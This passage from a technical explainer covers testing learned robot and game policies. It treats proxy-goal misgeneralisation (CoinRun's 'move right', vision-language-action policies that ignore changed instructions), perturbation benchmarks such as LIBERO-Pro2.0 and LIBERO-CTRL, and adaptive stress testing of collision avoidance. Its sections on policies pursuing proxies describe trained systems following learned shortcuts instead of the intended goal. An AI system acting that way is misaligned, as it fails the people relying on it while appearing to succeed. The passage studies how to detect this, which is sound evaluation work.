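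A better test leaves the scene unchanged and asks for a different task that is possible there. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO scenes. They recorded how often each policy completed the requested task, which corresponds to the intended return in the mazes, and how often it completed the scene's original task, which corresponds to the proxy return.

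| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Standard, no instruction | New instruction: requested task | New instruction: old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than two-thirds of the standard tasks. But in a group of tasks that all take place in the same scene, where only the instruction identifies the task, removing it reduced the success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%. This suggests that policies learn to use the instruction when the training scenes alone do not identify the task.

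The policies failed on some new instructions because they were unable to do the task. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up. Average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so some of the earlier failures came from policies going for the familiar object instead of the right one. The policies still failed most of the time after it was removed.

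### Policies that encode an instruction without following it

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only which object the robot was asked to pick up. The new target was visible and within reach, the destination stayed the same, and each object appeared in the training data, so a lack of capability was a less likely explanation for failure. In simulation, four policies went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of rollouts and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the old target in 80.8% of rollouts and the requested one in 10.8%. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

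The policies were still sensitive to language. On the tasks that share one scene, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. Even on the tasks used for the target swaps, the same change reduced success from 98.2% to 64.9%. Changing the instruction can therefore disrupt a policy without directing it to the right object, so evaluators need to record which object the robot goes for as well as whether its behaviour changes.

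The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the requested object from the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though the policies rarely went for that object. This accuracy is partly to be expected, because the probes used activity at the positions of the instruction's own words. Still, it shows that the policies had not lost the name of the target by that stage of processing.

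Other measurements suggested that the instruction had little influence on the actions. In π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26% to 28% of the measured input to action generation on LIBERO, and about 10% on the real robot. Training on the robot tasks also made the internal activity depend more on the scene and less on the target. The researchers do not claim that either finding explains the failures.

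The remedy Fang and colleagues tried provides some evidence that the policies contain usable information about the instruction. At each step, they compared the action predicted with the instruction to one predicted from vision alone, then exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% with a separately trained vision-only model. Most rollouts still failed, so evaluators cannot assume that a policy containing information about an instruction will follow it.

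Rephrasing an instruction does not test for this problem, because a policy that ignores the instruction will pass. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of rollouts both with the original wording and with a paraphrase.

### How to find candidate proxies

Evaluators can start by listing everything that regularly accompanied success in training, including places, directions, colours, shapes, other actors' behaviour, and intermediate steps such as collecting keys. They can then check how often each feature led to the same outcome as the intended goal in the training data. A feature that did so in 99.9% of scenarios is a stronger candidate for a proxy than one that did so in 60%.

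Langosco and colleagues expect policies to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because such proxies rely on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for further patterns by training 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Agents trained on one target and then another often remained attracted to features of the first.

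The preference for shape is the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result with the yellow gem, where the agent favored color, so evaluators should test both shape and color. Earlier goals can persist, which is a reason to include previous training on the list. If the warehouse robot first trained at a site where all deliveries went to a loading dock, the dock is a candidate proxy at the new site.

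Next, evaluators break each correlation while leaving the others in place:

| Regular feature of training | Scenario that breaks it | Behaviour that reveals the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The bay was at the end of the aisle | Put the addressed bay halfway along | The robot drives to the end |
| The addressed bay was the only lit one | Light a different bay | The robot enters the lit bay |
| Another robot had just entered the same bay | Send the other robot elsewhere | The robot follows it |
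| Heavy parcels always went to bay 3 | Address a heavy parcel to bay 5 | The robot takes it to bay 3 |

For each scenario, testers should use a scripted controller to confirm that the robot can achieve the intended goal. They also need to know how often the robot would succeed by accident, as with the invisible coin. For example, if the addressed bay lies directly on the route to the end of the aisle, the robot may cross the bay's sensor without aiming for the bay.

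Breaking one correlation at a time can leave another proxy intact. Suppose the addressed bay is halfway along the aisle but still the only one lit. A robot that follows lights will pass, and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that it reads the label. They should also break the strongest correlations together. If the addressed bay is halfway along and a third bay is lit instead, the robot's destination shows which feature it follows.

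If two explanations fit the same failure, evaluators can design a scenario to separate them. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall" both explained why the character ran past the coin, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. The character passed through the wall in all 114 runs in which it reached it, which supports "move right".

The policy's training algorithm included a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward, and the critic's estimates suggested a different proxy. They were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. An evaluator who had inspected only the critic would have predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

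### Objection: the designer has to guess the proxy

A policy can pass tests for every proxy on a list and still follow a feature that nobody thought to include. Using regret partly solves this problem, because high-regret scenarios can expose an unknown proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume in their theory that anyone knows the proxy in advance, but they do assume that developers can produce distinguishing scenarios and score the intended goal correctly in them.

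The first assumption limits any search. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing scenarios, the regret-based methods failed unless their edits could create some. They succeeded once edits could move the cheese freely. Designers therefore have to let the generator move the bay, but they don't have to guess that the robot heads for the end of the aisle. Searching can't reveal that a policy depends on a feature that is fixed in the generator, though held-out sites partly make up for this.

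### Objection: a policy may not have a goal

Saying that a robot "wants" to reach the end of the aisle may read too much into its behaviour. It might only be repeating a sequence of movements. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward $R$. The other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules $d$:

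$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or set of rules is beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the agent explanation gives its paths a higher probability on average. In a small grid world, this method gave the agent explanation a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new place.

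The method is hard to use outside small examples. Someone has to choose the weights, and the sums quickly become too large to compute. Marklund and colleagues also note that the definition does not specify what counts as a low reward.

Brown and Young provide evidence that goals can be a useful description of behaviour. They tested their agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 rollouts per pair, and gave each object a score so that

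$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, even though training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. But the agents were small networks in simple mazes, and other policies may be less consistent.

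The robot arms are a harder case because the old target stayed in its usual place when Jiang, Cao and colleagues changed the instruction. The robot might have been looking for that object or simply repeating a location or a movement. Swapping the two objects would separate these explanations, because a robot looking for the old target would reach for it in its new position instead of the usual one.

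Evaluators can report either result without claiming that the policy has a goal. They could write that robot B drove to the end of the aisle in 93% of scenarios where the addressed bay was elsewhere. That is enough to predict that the robot will deliver parcels to the wrong place in any warehouse with bays along the aisle.

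## Controlled perturbations and distribution shift

A perturbation is a controlled change to a scenario that leaves the task and its success condition the same. For example, a tester might wet the floor of a warehouse where a robot delivers parcels, since the robot should still take the same parcel to the same bay. Moving the bay would not count as a perturbation because it changes where the robot has to go. Testers use perturbations to find out how a policy copes with distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions of training and those of testing or deployment.

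### What can shift

Wibowo and colleagues derive their five kinds of shift from the probability of everything that happens in one step:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The world is in state $s$, the policy receives observation $o$, the system outputs action $a$, the world moves to state $s'$, and the reward rule gives $r$. Each part of this process can change while the others stay the same. The state $s$ can be changed independently only at the start of a run, because every later state results from the previous step.

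| What shifts | Factor | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | $p(s)$ | The robot starts from a different door |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | Dust covers the camera lens |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Developers round the network's numbers so that it runs on a cheaper chip |
| Dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The floor is wet |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The company starts deducting points for late deliveries |

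Some perturbations are easy to misclassify. An unfamiliar wall colour changes the starting conditions, because the wall itself is different, while a tinted lens changes only the observation. A worn motor changes the dynamics, because the same command moves the robot differently.

Any of the five can already differ from training when the robot enters service, change later, or both. Movement around the robot counts as a shift only if it differs from the movement in training. For example, the dynamics are unchanged if people still cross the aisle as they did during training, but they shift if people start riding scooters. If the reward changes, a policy that has stopped learning will act exactly as before, so its developers need a new metric, and a perturbation test won't help.

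### Why robustness to one shift does not carry over to another

Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for simulated robot hands. In the training scenes, policies trained with the PIE-G method succeeded in about 86% of runs, and those trained with SGQN in about 89%. Under strong colour changes, PIE-G's success rate fell to 60% and SGQN's to 32%. Under strong camera changes, SGQN did better, at 51% compared with 16% for PIE-G. The changes were the same for both methods, so the reversal can't be due to one test being harder than the other.

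The team found similar reversals in policies that kept learning after the change. They trained three algorithms in a gridworld and changed one component after 250 of 400 episodes. When the obstacles began to move, the DQN algorithm finished with a 91% success rate and PPO with 40%. When the researchers instead offset the agent's view by one cell, PPO finished at 90% and DQN at 61%. Each figure averages only five training runs, and results varied widely between them, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

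### How to build a perturbation

A perturbation must leave the correct outcome unchanged, which rules out removing the target object or changing the meaning of the instruction.

A perturbed task must also remain possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* checked this by hand for 1,648 perturbed versions of LIBERO tasks. In each of six rounds, the researchers ran π0.5 twice on every version and watched the recordings, 19,776 in all. They looked for objects out of reach, blocked routes and changes that happened at the wrong moment, and checked timing faults against execution logs where necessary. They corrected or removed the faulty versions.

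A success by any policy or scripted controller proves that the task was possible, which a recording of a failed attempt can't do. For the warehouse robot, the check has to include the time limit, because a two-minute limit guarantees failure if the robot needs two and a half minutes to cross a wet floor safely.

Testers also need a way to compare the severity of different perturbations. In one published experiment that Wibowo and colleagues discuss, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced a simulated runner's return from 5,751 to 901 when added to its observations, and to 3,790 when added to its actions. Noise of that size may be a large disturbance to one and a small disturbance to the other, so the results don't show that the policy is generally more sensitive to bad observations.

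Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, describe a benchmark called LIBERO-CTRL that defines severity more carefully. They divide each change $\Delta p_i$ in a parameter by a fixed scale $\sigma_i$ for that parameter, then combine the results as if they were distances at right angles:

$$u_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

For example, the scale is 3.48° for moving the camera sideways around the scene and 4.77° for raising it. A camera moved 10.4° sideways and 19.1° upwards has changed by 3 and 4 units, so its severity is 5. The benchmark has three severity levels (2, 4 and 8), with ten combinations of changes at each.

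| Factor | Basis of the scale | Size of the change at severity 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A chosen physical range | 27.9°, if all of it is sideways movement |
| Robot's starting pose | Distances between LIBERO's standard starting positions | 20.6 cm, if all of it is displacement |
| Actuation | Measured error in the arm's path | About 40 mm of error |
| Language | None | The most heavily reworded paraphrases |

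This makes severities comparable within a factor, but less so across factors, because a camera change of 4 may differ in likelihood or difficulty from a lighting change of 4.

Testers should vary each factor alone before combining several. If a robot fails on a wet floor with a dirty lens, they can't tell which change caused the failure unless they have also tested each one separately.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven factors

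*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies this approach to seven factors in LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in about 97% of standard LIBERO rollouts, averaged 69.6%. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, list its scores alongside those of a version trained on the benchmark's own perturbed demonstrations:

| Factor changed | Standard training | Training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% | 93.9% |
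| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% | 30.3% |

The extra training almost solved the camera problem but did not improve performance when the starting position changed. Wei and colleagues' own model shows a similar pattern, and its score for changed starting positions fell from 48.8% to 41.8%.

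A policy's robustness also depends on its sensors. When the camera position changed, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a camera on the robot's wrist scored 56.4%, while a version without one scored 10.4%.

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% for changed starting positions. But the model in *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which was not trained on the perturbations in *LIBERO-Plus*, scored only 73.0% on that benchmark, compared with 98.1% on standard LIBERO.

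### LIBERO-Pro2.0: changes before and during a rollout

All the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* are in place before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 shifts of this static kind and adds 20 runtime shifts, which a trigger sets off partway through, for example when the robot approaches an object or begins to carry it. The shifts fall into six groups:

- the position and shape of the objects that matter to the task
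- the surroundings
- the observations
- the timing and execution of actions
- the robot's own state
- the wording of the instruction

The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. These are some of the results:

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
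| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, success rates without a shift ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered success rates by an average of 32 percentage points, to 33.9–71.2%, and runtime shifts lowered them by an average of 26.5 points, to 35.3–81.8%. The two policies from methods intended to improve robustness lost about as much as the others.

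The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points without a shift but trailed it by 10.8 under static shifts and by 3.7 under runtime shifts. With only eight tasks, the last difference could easily be due to chance. Much of FastWAM's loss under static shifts came from lasting changes to its camera images. It averaged 5.2% under these changes but 90.7% under temporary faults in the image stream and similar timing problems. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) found the same weakness in a separate benchmark of mid-task changes, where FastWAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when sensor noise began partway through.

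Seven of the static shifts, which are made before the rollout, have a runtime counterpart made during it. In one pair, testers move the receptacle either before the rollout or after the robot has grasped the object. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts with the early move and 29.2% with the late one. π0.5 did better with the late move, at about 78% compared with 64%. For camera changes, LingBot-VA scored 6.3% with a static offset and 60.8% with movement during the rollout.

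Results for a static shift therefore don't predict results for the same kind of shift introduced during a rollout. The difference in scores isn't purely an effect of timing, however, because the shifts can also differ in duration and size. A camera offset set at the start lasts for the whole rollout, whereas a later movement may be brief or smaller.

To test whether policies use what they see after a runtime shift, the researchers froze the camera images at the last frame before the change and kept them frozen for about an eighth of a normal rollout. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, π0.5 succeeded in 21.1% of rollouts with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% and 50.0%, respectively. The original motion would evidently have worked in many of these rollouts, but seeing the obstacle led the policies to abandon it without finding a good alternative.

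The same label can cover very different tests. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, path obstacles during the rollout lowered the score of each of the five policies examined most closely by more than 70 points. In *LIBERO-MAX*, path constraints lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.3 points across 14 policies. Low scores on the unperturbed tasks may explain part of the difference, since the score of a policy that rarely succeeds can't fall far, but the obstacles probably also differ in severity.

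*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also does not vary mass, friction, stiffness or damping, so a good score is no evidence that a robot can handle a heavier bottle or a slippery one.

### Does training on perturbations transfer?

The same team trained π0.5 further on 800 standard demonstrations and 800 perturbed ones, which covered five pairs of static and runtime shifts. They then applied the same shifts to tasks held out from this extra training.

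| Shift | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Receptacle moved | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot's state changed | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% | 22.2 |

The training transferred to new tasks, but the average gain of 22 points is misleading because the obstacle shift accounts for 15 of those points. The mean gain on the other four shifts was under 9 points.

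This experiment tested new tasks under familiar shifts. The best evidence on unfamiliar shifts comes from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the perturbations in *LIBERO-Plus*, which raised its average on that benchmark from 69.6% to 79.6%. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the same version scored 59.2% under static shifts, compared with 58.9% for the original, and 63.8% under runtime shifts, compared with 64.6%. Many of the factors have similar names in the two benchmarks, so even a modest change in how a shift is implemented may be enough to cancel the benefit of training on it. Developers who train on perturbations should keep some kinds for testing only.

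### Combined perturbations

Conditions often change together. On a rainy day, the warehouse floor is wet and the robot's lens may be dirty. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests five policies on 20 combinations of changes. The policy π0.5 succeeded in about 78% of rollouts when the receptacle moved and 66% when the object dropped on the way. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should succeed in about 51% of rollouts when both happen (0.78 × 0.66), but it succeeded in 22.9%.

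Another result from the same test looks less reliable. Success rates were 70–88% with a tighter fit between object and container and 87–99% with a different object colour, but combining the two changes reduced all five policies to 9–13%. That is close to 12.5%, the score of a policy that always succeeds in one of the eight tasks and never in the others. Two other combinations that included the tighter fit gave almost the same scores. The paper does not report a feasibility check for combinations, so some of these tasks may have been impossible. Testers should repeat the check for every combination, even if each change passed it alone.

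Sawada and Kasahara designed LIBERO-CTRL to show how the effects of single perturbations relate to their combined effect. They tested six policies on 400 cases, each a LIBERO task with a fixed starting state. At each level of severity, they ran every case once under each of six perturbations (camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, actuation and wording) and once with all six together.

Let $Y_a(x)$ be 1 if the policy succeeds in case $x$ under perturbation $a$ alone and 0 if it fails, and let $S_a$ be the average of $Y_a$ over all cases. Let $Y_{\text{sim}}(x)$ be the result with all six at once. Three success rates follow:

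$$S_{\text{indep}} = \prod_{a=1}^{6} S_a, \qquad S_{\text{conj}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{a=1}^{6} Y_a(x)\Big], \qquad S_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{sim}}(x)]$$

The first predicts how often a case would survive all six separate tests if the failures were independent. The second is the share of cases that actually did. The third is the success rate under all six perturbations at once. The gap between the first and the last splits exactly into two parts:

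$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}})}_{D} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}})}_{I}$$

$D$ depends on whether different perturbations cause failures in the same cases. $I$ is the further change when they act together.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate this with six invented cases. Three perturbations cause one failure each, all in different cases, and the other three perturbations cause none. The independence prediction is $(5/6)^3 = 0.579$. Three of the six cases survive every separate test, so the observed conjunction is 0.500. When all the perturbations are applied at once, two cases succeed, or 0.333. This gives $D = 0.500 - 0.579 = -0.079$ and $I = 0.333 - 0.500 = -0.167$.

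**Emergent failures and compensated successes.** The value of $I$ doesn't show which cases changed. A case that survives all six separate tests but fails the combined one is an emergent failure. A case that fails at least one separate test but passes the combined one is a compensated success. If $k$ of $N$ cases succeed both ways, $b$ are emergent failures and $c$ are compensated successes, then $S_{\text{conj}} = (k+b)/N$ and $S_{\text{sim}} = (k+c)/N$. Subtracting gives $I = (c-b)/N$, so the two kinds of change cancel. In the six-case example, three different outcomes are consistent with the same totals:

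| The two cases that pass the combined test | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Cases that change | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both had passed every separate test | 1 | 0 | 1 of 6 | −0.167 |
| One had, the other had not | 2 | 1 | 3 of 6 | −0.167 |
| Neither had | 3 | 2 | 5 of 6 | −0.167 |

The cancellation also occurs in the real results. At medium severity, 13.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes, so $I$ was only 0.25 points even though 27.25% of cases had changed outcome. The largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA at medium severity. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed the combined test in 13% of cases, and three-quarters of those failures were emergent, so the separate tests did not reveal them.

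$D$ was positive at every severity for the five policies with enough successes to analyse. Different perturbations tended to cause failures in the same cases, so more cases survived all the separate tests than would be expected if failures were independent.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. Three of the six policies, including VLA-JEPA, choose actions partly at random, so a case can fail in one run and pass in an identical one. If every rollout had a 3% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the perturbations, about 17% of cases would fail at least one of the six separate tests. Nearly all of those would pass the combined test and count as compensated successes.

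Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for these three policies, and the rates of both kinds of change moved by less than 3 points. This doesn't rule out random failures, which would produce similar rates each time. Testers could measure the effect of randomness directly by running the same perturbed cases twice and counting how many outcomes differ. This concern doesn't apply to policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. For one of those, UniVLA, outcomes still changed in 29% of cases at mild severity.

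The combined test can't show which perturbations interact. Testing every pair of the six perturbations would add 15 tests, so testers can start with the six separate tests and the combined one, and test pairs only if they find many emergent failures.

### How to report the results

A report should give the success rate for each factor at each severity, next to the rate for the same scenarios without the perturbation. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) does this for a policy that succeeded in 73.8% of unperturbed household rollouts:

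| Factor | Loss, level 1 | Loss, level 2 | Loss, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image blur | 18.8 points | 51.3 points | 73.8 points |
| Position of the robot's base | 7.5 points | 15.0 points | 26.3 points |

The policy failed every rollout with level 3 blur but succeeded in 55% with slight blur, which a test at level 3 alone would not have revealed. The 7.5-point loss from changing the robot's position at level 1 could be chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. Losses in the benchmark did not always grow steadily with severity, so testers can't safely estimate the loss at an untested level from the levels on either side.

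To compare two policies, testers should run both on the same perturbed scenarios and count the cases in which only one succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a model design called JAM with a baseline in this way on 1,506 tasks from *LIBERO-Plus*. With one underlying model, JAM alone succeeded in 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and the baseline alone in 9. With another underlying model, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference. Averaging the results over both models would have hidden that JAM showed a clear advantage with only one of them.

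A single robustness score can hide a complete failure under one type of shift. MolmoAct2 had the best average under the static shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, at 71.2%, but never succeeded when testers changed the timing of its control loop. LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7% of rollouts with that change, so the task was still possible. Timing is only one of the 22 static shifts, so it barely affects the average.

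The ranking also depends on how many variants of each factor the designers included. If each of the six groups counted equally, LingBot-VA would rise from third to first, with 76%, and MolmoAct2 would fall from first to fourth, with 66%.

### Objection: testers choose the perturbations that are easy to make

Darkening a simulated scene takes one line of code, but modeling a worn gearbox takes much more work. A benchmark may therefore include many lighting changes and no gearbox faults, regardless of what robots encounter in use. Using equal steps of severity doesn't correct this imbalance, because severity measures the size of a change, not how often it occurs.

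Developers can get the missing information from the field by logging floor grip, light levels, lens condition and motor response during supervised trials, or by fitting the same sensors to the carts that workers already push. If they set each scale $\sigma_i$ to the standard deviation of that quantity in the field, severity measures how unusual a condition is. For a single quantity with a normal distribution, about one reading in twenty lies beyond severity 2.

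The logs can also provide weights. If a share $w_k$ of deliveries takes place under condition $k$, and the policy succeeds in a share $S_k$ of test rollouts under that condition, the expected success rate in use is

$$S_{\text{field}} = \sum_k w_k S_k$$

Suppose the warehouse floor is dry for 90% of deliveries, damp for 8% and wet for 2%, and the robot succeeds in 96% of dry-floor tests, 85% of damp-floor tests and 40% of wet-floor tests. The expected success rate across deliveries is 94%, while the plain average of the three test results is 74%. Developers should still report the 40% separately, because a failure on a wet floor may injure someone.

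Conditions that tend to occur together need a joint weight. Suppose the floor is wet in 2% of deliveries and the lens is dirty in 2%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.04% of deliveries. But rain may cause both, and they might occur together in 1% of logged deliveries, which is 25 times as often. The combination would then be a clear priority for testing.

Wibowo and colleagues describe a method called NPDR that uses measurements from a real device to repeatedly update the range of physical parameters used for training in simulation. They tested it on a swinging pendulum. Evaluators could set the range of their perturbations in the same way.

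Logs can also miss shifts, and a log of the policy's own observations is the weakest kind. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of runs and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, but someone has mirrored the camera image. The first image of a run shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so a log of those images would not show that the starting positions and the camera have changed. An independent position sensor would reveal both.

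Logs also contain no data on conditions that haven't occurred yet. Hand-chosen perturbations are still useful for testing those conditions, as long as the report lists them separately and doesn't assign them an invented weight.

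## Searching for failures: stress tests and adversarial opponents

A fixed set of perturbations covers only the cases its designers chose, and random sampling seldom produces a rare failure. Testers can instead search for failures by writing difficult scenarios by hand, or by running an algorithm that changes the scenario, measures how close the policy came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next change.

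### Unit tests for cooperative agents

Software unit tests run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the correct answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes such tests for policies that play Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs cook and serve soup in a shared kitchen. The policy controls one chef, and the other stands in for a human partner. The researchers listed unusual states and partners, then turned each idea into a specific situation in which a person could easily tell what the policy should do. They dropped ideas that allowed several reasonable responses.

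| What is unusual | Situation | The policy passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A finished soup is sitting on the counter | Picks up the soup and serves it |
| The partner | The partner is carrying a soup and insists on walking through the policy's position | Moves out of the way |
| The partner's behaviour over time | The partner has stopped moving, like a player who has left the keyboard | Takes over the partner's work |

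Each test had several versions with different starting positions, because a learned policy may react to details that shouldn't matter. The researchers also played alongside the trained policies to get ideas for more tests.

No policy trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the tests that require memory, so it was possible to pass the tests.

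These unit tests catch failures that don't show up in average reward. In one experiment, the researchers started training episodes from situations recorded in games between people. Test scores generally rose, but average reward with 20 held-out simulated partners stayed flat or fell, so a developer who looked only at reward would have rejected the change. Average reward weights each situation by how often it occurs, and a situation such as an abandoned soup may rarely occur with those partners. A unit test scores that situation separately.

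A hand-written suite still covers only the failures that somebody imagined. Automated search can find others, but it needs limits. Knott and colleagues point out that an adversary with full control of the partner could stand at the serving counter and block every soup delivery.

### Adaptive stress testing

One way to limit a search is to prefer likely events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method in which a second learning agent, the search agent, controls the disturbances in a simulation. A disturbance is anything random that affects the policy's surroundings, such as wind, sensor error or the movements of other people. The method needs a model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of how probable each disturbance $x_t$ is in state $s_t$. In a run of $T$ steps, the search agent looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in the set of failures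 $E$:

$$\text{maximise} \quad p(x_0 \mid s_0)\; p(x_1 \mid s_1) \cdots p(x_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1}) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_T \in E$$

To solve this by reinforcement learning, the researchers turn it into a reward for the search agent:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

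$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for causing a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how far the run was from failing, so the search agent can distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. Summing log probabilities ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

The search proceeds as follows:

1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting state.
2. At each step, the search agent chooses a disturbance and the policy under test responds as usual.
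3. The simulator reports the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred and the miss distance.
4. The search agent adds up its rewards and uses the total to choose better disturbances in the next run, while still trying some that it has rarely used.
5. After a set number of runs, it returns the run with the highest total.

Suppose a worker walks near the warehouse robot for ten seconds. Each second, the worker keeps the same direction with probability 0.9 or changes it with probability 0.1. With a bonus of 100, three invented runs would score as follows:

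| Changes of direction | Outcome | Sum of log-probabilities | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision | −3.3 | 96.7 |
| 4 | Collision | −9.8 | 90.2 |
| 0 | The robot passes 2 m away | −1.1 | −3.1 |

The collision that takes only one change of direction gives the search agent its highest score. With a bonus of 0, the near miss would score highest, so the bonus has to be large enough to outweigh any difference in likelihood.

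Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to each sequence of events separately, so many unlikely sequences can still add up to a considerable risk. Adaptive stress testing also needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and the search can return a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

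### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are in danger of colliding. They defined a failure as a near collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search agent controlled the random part of the simulated pilots' flying. The pilots always obeyed the system's instructions after a delay of three to five seconds.

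The search agent could not read or set the internal state of the collision-avoidance software, so it instead chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight, which let the search return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there.

The researchers searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated flights per situation, and found near collisions in 18. They also searched 100 situations with three aircraft, using 1,000 flights per situation, and found near collisions in 25. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time.

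In one three-aircraft failure, ACAS X told all the aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they came closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem when the researchers reported it. It arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each one can receive conflicting messages from the other two.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

A search that rewards only likely failures can return many copies of an uninformative one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians and used the search to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to the first car after it had stopped well before the crosswalk, so the car could not have prevented the failure.

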